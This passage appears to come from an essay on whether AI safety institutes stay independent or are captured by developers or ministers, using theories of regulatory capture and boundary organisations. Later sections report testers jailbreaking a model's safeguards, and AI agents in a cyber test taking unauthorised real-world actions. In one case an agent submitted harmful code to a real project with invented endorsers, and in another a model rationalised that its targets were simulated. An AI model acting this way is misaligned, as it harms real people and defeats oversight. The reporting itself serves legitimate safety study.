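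It lasted about two years. Reich-Graefe retells the story in *Intermediation in intermediation*, drawing on Tuunainen's research. The group's leader had also chaired the department, but she resigned as chair just as the company began, in protest at a reorganisation. Her successor, a professor of agroecology, insisted on correct procedure and asked her to account for the company's activities. They disagreed about the chair's authority, teaching loads, and who owned the research materials and patents. The university had few rules for such cases. Finnish law gave scientists the rights to their inventions, but the university was then trying to get them to transfer those rights to it.

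In late 1999 the university split the hybrid. The academic projects moved to another institute, the company moved to the university's business incubator, and each side barred the other from using its results. By the end of 2000 the academic projects had ended, the company was fully independent, and the leader had resigned to join a multinational in the United States.

Reich-Graefe blames the hybrid's lack of a legal structure. The university and the company each had a legal identity, but the hybrid had none, so nobody was responsible for defending it. Reich-Graefe proposes a separate research centre, owned jointly by the university, the company and the public funders, that would hold the patents and settle disputes. This might have helped with the patents and would at least have made the hybrid harder to dissolve, but it is less clear how it would have settled an argument about teaching.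 The trouble may have come as much from people having two jobs with conflicting duties as from the lack of a legal structure, and a new legal entity would not by itself remove those conflicts.

The case is awkward for Ranga and Etzkowitz's claim about triads, because the conflict destroyed the hybrid even though the state was present as a third party throughout. One could reply that the funding agencies never tried to mediate and were hardly neutral after paying for commercialisation. That seems right, but it means a third party helps only if it has the will and the standing to intervene.

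Tuunainen concludes more broadly that the theory pays too little attention to the contradictions inside hybrids. Etzkowitz had expected such problems to fade as universities grew used to their new role. A single case cannot refute that, since Helsinki may have been early in that adjustment. Yet Reich-Graefe quotes a similar complaint from Garrett-Jones and colleagues, that the triple-helix model does not explain how organisations between the spheres are best "structured, managed and sustained".

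AI safety institutes are better protected than the Helsinki group in one respect, because each has a settled place within the state. A dispute between two professors could not end UK AISI. But its institutional home belongs to the state alone, whereas Reich-Graefe wanted joint ownership across the spheres.

### When universities withdraw

A hybrid can also lose one of its strands and carry on. Leydesdorff and Meyer found that university patenting had risen for decades and then levelled off or declined at most of the leading universities they examined. The University of California's American patents peaked at 468 in 2002. They also cite research showing that universities were founding fewer companies and that university incubators had weaker links with research. Many of the patenting offices and incubators presumably stayed open with less university involvement.

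Leydesdorff and Meyer suggest that universities returned to their main work because they had begun to compete on international rankings, which rewarded publications and mostly ignored patents. The University of Tokyo was an exception. Its patenting continued to rise, probably because the Japanese government gave it strong incentives. This explanation is persuasive, and it suggests that a government can keep a university committed to patenting when other pressures weaken that commitment.

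But this explanation came after the fact. The early triple-helix literature gave reason to expect that universities would become steadily more entrepreneurial. When patenting fell, Leydesdorff and Meyer concluded that the theory still held, because universities now took part through more flexible arrangements that the parties could form and dissolve as needed. If both a rise and a fall in university patenting fit the theory, neither is much evidence for or against it.

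### A prediction for AI safety institutes

Universities have a weak role in most AI safety institutes, and the most specific prediction the theory supports is about the effect of this weakness. If two selection environments tend to lock together and a third keeps them open to change, such an institute should behave like a partnership between government and industry alone. The two would first settle into a routine that suits both, such as confidential testing before a release, and few outsiders would be able to disrupt it. Later, if advantages accumulate as in the two-compartment model, the institute should drift towards one or the other.

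No triple-helix theorist has made this prediction about AI safety institutes. It combines an argument about selection environments with a model of tipping. It also applies both to single organisations, a smaller scale than Leydesdorff usually considers.

A defender of the theory could also argue that the absence of a university from UK AISI's governance matters little, provided that academic ideas and people keep unsettling what ministers and developers find convenient. Leydesdorff and Zawdie consider the university "institutionally less powerful" than the other two strands everywhere. It influences them by supplying new knowledge and a constant flow of students. The institute's own researchers might also fill the university's role, since Ranga and Etzkowitz expect one sphere to take over the work of another that is weak. The prediction would then apply most strongly to institutes that publish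 little and employ few academics.

If an institute drifted towards government, it would increasingly choose its tests to suit ministers' priorities, draw its leaders from the civil service, and report its findings mainly to officials. If it drifted towards industry, developers would increasingly shape the tests and decide what becomes public, and the institute would avoid work they dislike. Neither kind of drift is capture in itself, because a ministry that steers its own directorate may well be serving the public.

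Evidence against the prediction would be an institute with hardly any academic influence that stays evenly balanced between government and developers for many years, or one with a strong university that drifts as fast as the rest. Singapore's university-hosted institute is the best place to look for the second case, although public funding could pull it towards government anyway.

Triple-helix theory does not predict which side will win. In Leydesdorff and Meyer's model, the winner may depend on a chance event near the start. Government seems more likely to win because it pays the running costs and appoints the director, while the developers compete with each other and have trouble acting as a single partner. But that reasoning is based on who has money and authority, and it doesn't require triple-helix theory.

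The theory also provides no timetable. The Helsinki hybrid broke up in about two years, while the change in aircraft design took more than twenty. The oldest AI safety institutes have existed for only three years, so the absence of drift in one of them so far is not evidence against the theory.

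## What do other theories predict about stability and capture?

Triple-helix theory leaves out who pays officials and who can punish them. Theories of capture begin with these questions, but they are mostly about regulators of railways, airlines or banks, whereas most AI safety institutes cannot order a company to do anything. Two other theories, one about science and politics and one about organisations with conflicting goals, deal more directly with stability.

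### Regulation as something an industry acquires

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it covers and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Companies want to use the state's power to coerce people, which even the largest company lacks. They may seek subsidies, protection from new competitors, measures against substitute products, or fixed prices. Stigler expected a powerful industry to prefer protection to subsidies, because new firms would soon enter the industry and claim a share of the money.

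His main example is the weight limits that every American state imposed on trucks by the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across 48 states, limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where rail journeys were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less, and where the roads were good. Together these three factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheeled trucks. The effect of good roads may have nothing to do with special interests, since heavy trucks damage bad roads.

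Applied to AI, Stigler's theory suggests that large developers would want tests that are expensive to pass, because small competitors could not afford them. But an institute cannot keep anyone out of the market unless it can block releases. Companies would therefore have little interest in capturing it until a legislature makes passing its tests a condition of selling a model.

Stigler's article is now the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it never uses that phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

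### An official who can hide a result

Stigler's examples are mostly about how industries obtain favourable laws. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, looked at a later stage, when an agency already supervises a firm and reports to Congress. The firm knows something about its costs that Congress does not. The agency sometimes finds evidence of it, and can show the evidence or pretend to have found nothing, because Congress lacks the time and expertise to check. The firm makes extra profit as long as Congress doesn't know, so it is willing to reward the agency for keeping quiet.

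For an AI safety institute, the hidden fact would be a model's dangerous ability or weak safeguard, and a minister would take the place of Congress. The reward is rarely a cash bribe. Laffont and Tirole mention the hope of a job with the firm, friendly personal relations, political donations to people with power over the agency, and the firm not criticising the agency in public. These rewards are inefficient, so in the model a benefit worth 1 to the official costs the firm 1 + λ, where λ is the amount lost in the transfer.

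Suppose that concealment is worth 100 to a developer and that λ is 1.5. Each unit of benefit to the official then costs the developer 2.5, so an official with evidence can gain at most 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 by hiding it. The government must therefore pay at least 40 for disclosure. If testers find such evidence in one test out of ten, paying 40 each time costs the government an average of 4 per test.

| Value of concealment to the developer | Cost to the developer of giving the official 1 | Lowest reward that secures disclosure |
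|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 40 |
| 100 | 5 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 50 | 5 | 10 |

The government can reduce the necessary reward by making it harder for the developer to influence the institute, for example by barring staff from taking jobs at companies they have just tested. It can also reduce what the developer stands to lose from disclosure. Laffont and Tirole expect governments to reduce this potential loss, even when doing so has drawbacks. In their case of a regulated monopoly, the government does this by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs.

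An institute without regulatory powers already has low stakes of this kind, because a bad result cannot by itself stop a release. On this theory, its weakness partly protects it from capture, and the danger should grow as its results have more consequences. Giving the institute a veto would strengthen it but should also make capture more likely.

Civil servants don't usually get a bonus for reporting bad news, but researchers gain reputation by publishing their findings. Publication therefore rewards disclosure, and an institute that stops publishing removes that reward. However, rewarding testers for alarming results could produce false alarms. Laffont and Tirole assume that officials can hide evidence but not invent it, whereas testers have some room to exaggerate because they choose how hard to push a model.

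Rivalry between developers may not solve the problem, even though a company's competitors would like its failures to come out. Laffont and Tirole find that the distortions caused by several interest groups can add up instead of cancelling out, although the groups in their model are a firm and its consumers, not competing firms. They also find that a group has more power when it wants to keep Congress ignorant than when it wants Congress informed. Their companion paper considers public hearings, where advocacy groups can act as watchdogs and challenge an agency that sides with industry. Advocacy groups don't have this opportunity when an evaluation is confidential.

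The model also assumes that Congress wants what is best for society, which Laffont and Tirole admit is an oversimplification. If the minister wants a result hidden, nobody in the model would pay for disclosure.

### Coming to think like the industry

An official may also side with a company without being rewarded for it. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, and his *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes three ways it can happen. Officials are more easily persuaded by people they see as members of their own group, by people of high status, and by people they know socially.

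The evidence for these tendencies comes mostly from experiments outside government. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, although the army had assigned them to platoons at random. In another experiment, participants offered more money to people the experimenters had named "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the stars had in effect been picked by chance.

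Kwak thinks American financial regulators were susceptible to all three before the 2007–2009 crisis. Many people moved between the agencies and the banks, and few joined a bank regulator to protect consumers. In 2010, a bank executive mistook an official from the bank's regular regulator for a member of the new consumer protection agency. The official replied, "No, I'm one of you." Such regulators typically keep staff on site at large banks.

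Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to study it. AI safety institutes deal with complex issues and need specialists, which gives them a reason to hire people who share a background with developers' staff. His theory predicts that such an institute would gradually come to see risk as developers do. It might test thoroughly for the dangers that developers worry about and neglect the ones they don't, even if its staff were honest.

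The same mechanisms can favour other groups. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join to protect the environment and which some critics accuse of being too close to environmental groups. Many people presumably join AI safety institutes because they share safety researchers' concerns. Their friends, former colleagues and intellectual heroes may belong to that research community and could influence which risks the institutes' staff study.

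Industry can also influence an agency through the experts that the agency consults. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter discuss the economist Luigi Zingales's question of whether industry has captured academic economists. If it has, an honest official who relies on their advice may still serve the industry's interests. The same worry applies to AI research wherever developers pay for much of it.

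Cultural capture and honest persuasion look much the same from outside. Kwak says it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs, and he completely concedes this problem in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016). The problem doesn't make the theory false, but it makes a list of an institute's former OpenAI employees very weak evidence of capture.

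### What would prove capture?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They allow that other groups, such as unions, can also capture an agency.

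A claim of capture should include a definition of the public interest that opponents could show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards that of a particular group, and evidence that the group deliberately caused a significant part of the shift. It is not enough to show that the group had a motive, or that it benefited, since almost every policy benefits somebody. Carpenter and Moss apply the same requirements to cultural capture.

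Moss and Carpenter describe a 1927 case that shows why this strictness is useful. The Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasters, and scholars later attributed the decision to existing stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the records and found no evidence of improper pressure. Listeners and radio manufacturers had also supported the decision because it kept costs down and reception good.

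The standard requires proof of intent, and companies rarely document an attempt to divert an agency, so it will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge. Empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was "scarce" in any case, according to a 2006 review by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that Moss and Carpenter quote.

Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose an agency costs the public 4 and provides benefits worth 10. If an industry's influence destroys 2 of the benefits, the public still gains 4, and Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture. If the influence destroys 7, the public loses 1 and would be better off without the agency, or with a new one. This is strong capture, which they think is rare. By the same reasoning, even proof that developers had influenced an institute would not show that a government should close it.

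Stigler worried about companies that acquire regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think that companies today more often get an agency to make weaker rules or enforce them less, which they call corrosive capture. In an institute, this would probably take the form of missing work, such as a test the staff never ran or a report they never finished.

The first requirement is the hardest for an institute to meet, because many institutes have no law defining their task. A reasonable definition of their public purpose is to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in advanced models early enough for somebody to act, and to tell the people who can. Critics could object that this leaves out bias, jobs and economic growth. But it is specific enough for evidence to count against an institute, such as evidence that its staff knew of a serious flaw and told nobody outside the company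 that made the model.

### Control by politicians

Ordinary capture theory looks mainly at industry, but politicians can change an agency more directly. Laffont and Tirole note that Congress can abolish or reorganise an agency, change its remit, cut its budget and hold embarrassing investigations. The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll argued in 1987 that such punishments control officials only imperfectly. Legislators therefore also write procedures into the law that keep pushing an agency towards the results they want long after they have stopped paying attention.

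A law of this kind restricts later ministers as well as officials. If a statute requires an institute to test certain models and report to the legislature, a new minister who wants to end that work has to change the law or openly ignore it. This theory predicts that an institute without that protection, which exists only by a minister's decision, will change its priorities whenever the government's change.

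Carpenter's earlier book, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), examines American government departments between 1862 and 1928 and explains how some nevertheless got their own way. Officials in the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained considerable freedom by becoming known for work that nobody else could do and by finding supporters in many groups. Politicians then found it difficult to overrule them. An institute could also resist political pressure if ministers, researchers and companies all valued its expertise. But such a reputation usually takes a long time to build, and support from developers alone would protect the institute from ministers by making it dependent on industry.

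Political influence is easy to mistake for capture by industry. Moss and Carpenter report two cases from their book. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the American mine safety agency affected its enforcement after mining accidents, beyond the mining industry's own influence. Christopher Carrigan studied the agency that supervised offshore oil drilling before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. Oil companies influenced it, but voters and legislators had also pushed it to favour the industry and given it aims that were hard to reconcile.

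Whether control by the executive counts as capture depends on what one takes the institute's purpose to be. A minister can never capture an institute whose purpose is whatever the current minister wants, but if the founding purpose is permanent, every change of policy after an election looks like capture. A sensible middle position is that an elected government may openly change an institute's purpose, but captures the institute if it uses it to benefit one group, such as a party or a favoured company, while still claiming to serve the public.

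### Answering to scientists and politicians

The political scientist David Guston has a more hopeful view of bodies that serve two sides. He begins with the difficulty that politicians cannot judge the work they pay scientists to do. In *Science Policy*, a chapter of his book on research, he treats this as a relation between a principal and an agent. For decades after the Second World War, American politicians largely assumed that scientists would police themselves and that useful results would follow. Guston dates the end of this arrangement to about 1980 in *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology.

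New bodies then took over some of the checking. *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) calls such a body a boundary organisation. It involves people from both science and politics, and professionals who mediate between them. It answers separately to each side and produces things that both can use for their own ends. One of Guston's cases is technology transfer at the National Institutes of Health, the American medical research agency. A patent brings a scientist credit and perhaps royalties, and gives a politician evidence that public money produces something useful.

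Accountability to both sides should keep such a body stable. If it leans too far towards one side, the other will notice and object, and both have a reason to keep it going because they need what it provides. In *Boundary Organizations*, Lemos and Kirchhoff describe the two dangers it has to avoid: politics distorting the science and science dominating policymaking.

Guston's theory predicts that an AI safety institute will be stable as long as independent scientists and ministers can both hold it to account. A published evaluation would serve both groups, since ministers learn about a risk and researchers learn a method that others can check. If outside scientists can no longer see the institute's work, it should begin to drift towards politics. This prediction is easier to test than the triple-helix one because it specifies what would change first, which is outside scientists' view of the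 work.

Developers have no obvious place in Guston's theory. If they were counted on the side of science because they know most about their models, an institute would answer equally to ministers and to the companies it tests, and would be close to being captured. Guston's argument works for institutes only if the scientific side consists mainly of researchers who do not depend on developers.

Guston's theory has trouble explaining the fate of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science from the 1970s. Its board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and it drew on panels of outside experts, so it answered to both sides about as well as any such body could. Congress still stopped funding it in 1995, after the Republicans won a majority and looked for savings. A defender of Guston could reply that too few members of Congress needed its reports. That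 is plausible, but it would mean that the office's survival depended more on demand for its work than on its accountability.

### Central and compatible logics

In 2014 the management scholars Marya Besharov and Wendy Smith proposed an explanation of why some hybrids are full of conflict and others are not. They start from the institutional logics that an organisation combines. For example, *Dockets Deals and Sagas* says that university technology transfer offices mix commercial and academic rules. It also cites a survey of 142 American universities in 2000, where all but ten had begun formal technology transfer.

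Besharov and Smith describe organisations by the centrality and compatibility of their logics. Centrality is the extent to which several logics, rather than just one, matter to an organisation's main work. Compatibility is the extent to which the logics call for consistent actions.

| | High compatibility | Low compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Several logics are central** | Aligned, with little conflict | Contested, with extensive conflict |
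| **One logic is central** | Dominant, with no significant conflict | Estranged, with moderate conflict |

An institute that hires academics to test secret models for a ministry is likely to be contested. Its researchers want to publish, its security officials want to keep results confidential, and both concerns are central to the work. The developers' commercial logic seems less central because they have no vote. But Besharov and Smith think dependence on an outside group's resources makes that group's logic more central, so an institute that relies on the developers' models could find it hard to keep commercial concerns from becoming central too.

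Managers can reduce such conflict. Besharov and Smith argue that hiring and training affect compatibility, because people without strong loyalty to one logic find it easier to combine several. An institute could also agree in advance on which results to publish and when, so that its staff do not fight over every report.

The theory implies that conflict within an institute should fall if it becomes less of a hybrid, for example if a government turns it into a purely security body and the academics leave. Its budget and staff numbers might then look very stable, even though it had lost much of what made it useful to science. Stable budgets and staffing therefore don't prove that an institute is still a hybrid.

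Researchers risk fitting the labels to the outcome if they call an institute "contested" only after a quarrel. They could avoid this by judging centrality and compatibility from mandates, job advertisements and publication rules before they look at what happened. Even then, the classification mainly covers conflict within organisations and does not predict whether a minister will close one.

### What is there to capture?

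A body without regulatory powers cannot grant licences or waive fines, so under Stigler's theory it would hardly be worth capturing. But it can still provide things that companies or ministers value.

The most obvious reason to capture an institute is the information it holds. An institute knows about weaknesses in unreleased models, and a developer may benefit if ministers hear of them late or in softened form. A developer could also benefit from learning about the tests in advance. A minister may want weaknesses kept quiet if they would embarrass a company that the government has promoted.

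Official contact is also a kind of endorsement, even if the institute never certifies a model. In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president against trying to abolish the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", although the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that it could help protect the railways from harsher laws. An institute with little power could be useful to developers for the same reasons. Carpenter and Moss, who quote the letter, warn that it is only an interested observer's prediction and doesn't prove that the railways ever captured the commission.

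Olney's point about harsher laws has a modern version, in which an institute gives a government a reason to delay legislation. Araujo and colleagues mention the concern that voluntary cooperation may weaken support for effective regulation. Legislators can always say they are waiting for the science of testing to mature. Sometimes they will be right to wait, since a law that relies on bad tests may do more harm than no law.

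In the long run, the agenda for later rules may be the most valuable thing to capture, because an institute's definitions and tests can become the starting point for legislation. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, explain that under the European Union's AI Act, evaluation results could lead the AI Office to demand safety measures, remove a model from the market or, in extreme cases, impose fines. A company that had persuaded testers to leave out an inconvenient risk would benefit for years after such a law came into force. By Laffont and Tirole's reasoning, influence therefore becomes more valuable as soon as companies expect binding rules, well before an institute has any powers.

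An institute can therefore be captured, but this is harder to detect than in a regulator, whose decisions are usually public. An article in ProMarket suggests measuring agencies against an agreed index of capture, but notes a lack of suitable measures and unbiased auditors. The signs below are a more modest substitute. Each is a reason to investigate, but a claim of capture would still have to meet Carpenter and Moss's three requirements. The signs of stability need the same care, because a captured institute can also be very stable.

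| Possible outcome | Observable sign | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by developers | Staff drop or soften a test after a developer objects. | The developer found a real flaw in the test. |
| Capture by developers | Bad results about partners stay secret, while similar results about other companies appear. | Publication would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. |
| Capture by developers | Officials who were lenient towards a company later take jobs there. | The decisions were sound, and few employers need such skills. |
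| Capture by the executive | Ministers hold back or alter findings that would hurt an ally or a favoured company. | A security review applies the same rules to every result. |
| Capture by the executive | Political loyalty decides who leads the institute, and tests change without a technical reason. | An elected government has openly set new priorities and chosen qualified people to carry them out. |
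| Capture by a research community | Staff pursue researchers' favourite problems, although the officials who use the results ask for other work. | Those problems are the most dangerous, or need an early start. |
| Capture by a research community | One small network supplies most staff, advisers and grant winners. | Few people have the necessary skills, and outsiders can compete fairly. |
| Stability | Purpose, budget and publication rules survive a change of minister. | The new minister has had no reason to interfere yet. |
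| Stability | The institute publishes a finding that embarrasses a developer or a minister, and keeps its access and funding. | The finding was too minor for anyone to retaliate. |
| Stability | Senior staff leave and the work continues as before. | One group already controls the institute and chose the successors. |

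## Have developers or researchers captured the institutes?

Developers have an obvious motive to capture an AI safety institute, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard a motive is weak evidence of capture. Anyone who alleges capture has to show that the institute's work moved away from its public purpose and that a developer deliberately caused much of the shift. If that purpose is to find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards early enough for somebody to act, an investigator should first check what happened to the institute's findings.

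### Findings that changed products

Many of the published findings concern jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works for most or all requests of a forbidden kind. Anthropic's post *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) describes universal jailbreaks found by the two institutes' staff, and credits the staff with helping the company improve its filters. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the testers received models at several stages of development and internal security information, which is unusually good access. OpenAI also described similar work in September 2025, including two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that the US institute reported and the company fixed within one business day.

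The British government makes a broader claim. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models and that its findings "lead to tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but he did not list the changes.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that two recent system cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, each list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by the US institute. UK AISI has more than three times as many staff, which may fully explain the difference. The US institute may also have found weaknesses that nobody published.

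These credits show that the institutes influence developers, but they are weaker evidence that developers don't influence the institutes. A private warning that leads to a fix suits both sides, and the developer gets a better product and can choose which findings to mention and how to describe them. A bad finding that arrives just as the developer wants to launch would be a harder test of an institute's independence.

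### The release of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but it had extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Anthropic had given UK AISI the launch version of the cyber safeguards to attack. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the institute's staff got answers to single hacking questions that the safeguards should have blocked within a few hours of starting. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a long one. They were still testing when Anthropic released the model.

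A week later, a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released it "regardless", and asked the government to give UK AISI the legal power to delay or prevent dangerous launches. Hansard's official record of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows the minister replying that sector regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks. The peer also mentioned instructions for producing dangerous substances, but the safeguard weaknesses in UK AISI's statement in the card concern hacking.

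In its account of the test, Anthropic does not mention repairing anything before release in response. It promised to improve the safeguards over time and to keep working with UK AISI. The institute was attacking the launch version, so a repair would probably have meant postponing the launch.

Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards before that point. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, got past an earlier version of the safeguards after five days. But the one repair Anthropic describes in detail came after the release. Amazon researchers had reported a technique, and a new filter blocked it in more than 99% of cases.

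The evidence on whether Anthropic was reckless to go ahead is mixed. Anthropic can point to a public contest in which outsiders made about 100,000 attempts and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. It also said that none of its testers, including UK AISI, had found a universal jailbreak before launch (Quartz, 2026). UK AISI warned that its results were interim and did not measure how strong these safeguards were compared with others. But Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand top experts for several days, and UK AISI's experts had some success within hours. Whether that means the safeguards fell short of that expectation depends on how much a partial bypass should count, and in June 2026 the industry had no agreed scale for judging that.

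Even if the release was a mistake, it is poor evidence of capture. UK AISI found the weakness and told the company, which published the finding on the day of the launch. A captured institute would have kept quiet about the weakness or searched less thoroughly. The peer is in effect complaining that UK AISI is weak, which a law could address without anyone having to prove improper influence.

The suspicion of capture is more plausible for ministers. When peers asked for red lines and legislation, the minister said that developers respect the institute and that it has "great relationships" with them. This fits Araujo and colleagues' concern that voluntary cooperation can weaken support for regulation. But the British government already preferred to leave regulation to existing sector regulators, and nothing in the exchange suggests that a developer talked it out of legislating.

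### Access withheld

UK AISI's next bad finding about Anthropic, published in August 2026, was more embarrassing. In a cyber test that July, AI agents had acted against real people outside the test. Ticong reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards.

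On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving UK AISI access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public reason.

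There is at least as much evidence that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration as that it was punishing UK AISI or evading review. The order of events suggests punishment, and the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, hints at evasion, but Anthropic had publicly acknowledged the July incident and accepted part of the blame. British officials reportedly thought the company was aligning itself with the administration. Later that month the White House asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, a US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

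If so, the policy might also cover Mythos 5.1. But the Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The official's account can be right only if the Americans had already checked GPT-6 Astra or made an exception for it.

On 12 October the British government announced that UK AISI would keep its access to new models. Narayan would not promise that this access was permanent. According to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

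Eleven days later UK AISI published a longer study of what Mythos 5 had done, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026). It found that in repeated simulations of the test, the model often used bad arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but the problem was particularly marked in Mythos 5. If somebody withheld Mythos 5.1 to make the institute more tactful, that did not stop it from publishing these findings.

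### How a threat could work without anyone making it

The institute's boldness in October doesn't settle the matter, because even a fairly small risk of losing access to a developer's models can keep an institute from publishing, without the developer making any threat. Suppose that publishing an awkward finding is worth 10 to an institute, that access to the developer's future models is worth 100, and that publishing adds a probability p of losing this access permanently. The expected loss is 100 × p, so the institute should publish only if p is below 10%.

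If ministers can get the access back, the institute would lose only a few months' models, worth 20, and should publish as long as p is below 50%. Having several developers to test also helps, because the institute can keep testing the others' models if it quarrels with one. UK AISI has both protections to some extent, which may be why it can risk criticising Anthropic. A smaller institute with one agreement and an indifferent minister would have neither protection.

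Outsiders can't see what an institute chose not to report. An institute that never loses access may be honest and lucky, or it may have learned what not to publish. Records of which tests the staff proposed, which they dropped and why would help to distinguish these cases, and an auditor could examine them in confidence. Until someone does, the claim that the risk of losing access restrains the institutes remains a reasonable suspicion based on incentives, and there is one public episode in which that risk failed to restrain an institute.

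### Should the testers also regulate?

Araujo and colleagues defend the present arrangement, arguing that institutes can work closely with industry more safely when other agencies regulate it. Laffont and Tirole's model supports this argument, since developers gain less from influencing testers who have no regulatory powers. The testers can also spend months with a developer's engineers without anyone negotiating over a penalty. If the testers become too friendly with the developer, a separate regulator can still be tougher.

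This last advantage exists only where a separate regulator has power over the models. In Britain, sector regulators deal with uses of AI in fields such as medicine or finance, but none is clearly responsible for a general model that helps people write malicious code. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

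The two sides are partly arguing about different powers, the power to see a model and the power to decide what happens to it. A government can grant the first without the second.

| | Testers cannot block a release | Testers can block or penalise |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers choose whether to give access** | UK AISI and the US institute | Unlikely to attract volunteers |
| **The law requires access** | A body like an accident investigator | EU AI Office |

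The US National Transportation Safety Board shows how compulsory access can work without regulatory power. It can demand evidence after a plane crash, but only the aviation regulator can ground a plane or write a rule. The board invites the manufacturer's engineers to take part in the investigation because they know the aircraft best. This gives the manufacturer some influence, but it can't respond to an unfavourable report by withholding evidence from the next investigation.

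The Great American AI Act, a draft US bill, would partly do this. As Transformer describes it, the draft would require the largest developers to have a licensed auditor but would not force them to follow the auditor's recommendations. The US institute would license and oversee the auditors. A company could still look for a lenient auditor, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how strictly the institute handled licensing.

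Compulsory access seems the better answer to the worry about discipline, and it keeps most of what Araujo and colleagues value in the separation. However, developers now give the institutes unfinished models, internal security information and some of their engineers' time, and a company that is merely obeying the law may provide only what the law specifies. A statute would have to leave room for voluntary help beyond the minimum.

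### People who change sides

Staff move between developers and institutes in both directions. Jade Leung, one of UK AISI's leaders, came from OpenAI, as did Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety at the US institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, went to Anthropic in 2025. Under her, the institute had signed one of its first access agreements with Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, also in 2025.

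The most recent dispute involves Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister. He accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a "clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether the government would consider any conflict too serious to manage by keeping the person out of certain decisions.

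Clifford's conflict of interest concerns ARIA's money and information, but it has some bearing on UK AISI because ARIA and Anthropic both back the institute's Alignment Project. Onwurah does not allege in her letter that he changed anything at UK AISI or misused his position at ARIA.

These moves would be evidence of capture only if someone found decisions that favoured a past or future employer. The public record is mild evidence against such favouritism. Despite Leung's connection with OpenAI, UK AISI reported in August that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions. Kelly's later job is relevant to the 2024 agreement only if she was already hoping for that job at the time, and OpenAI received an agreement on the same day.

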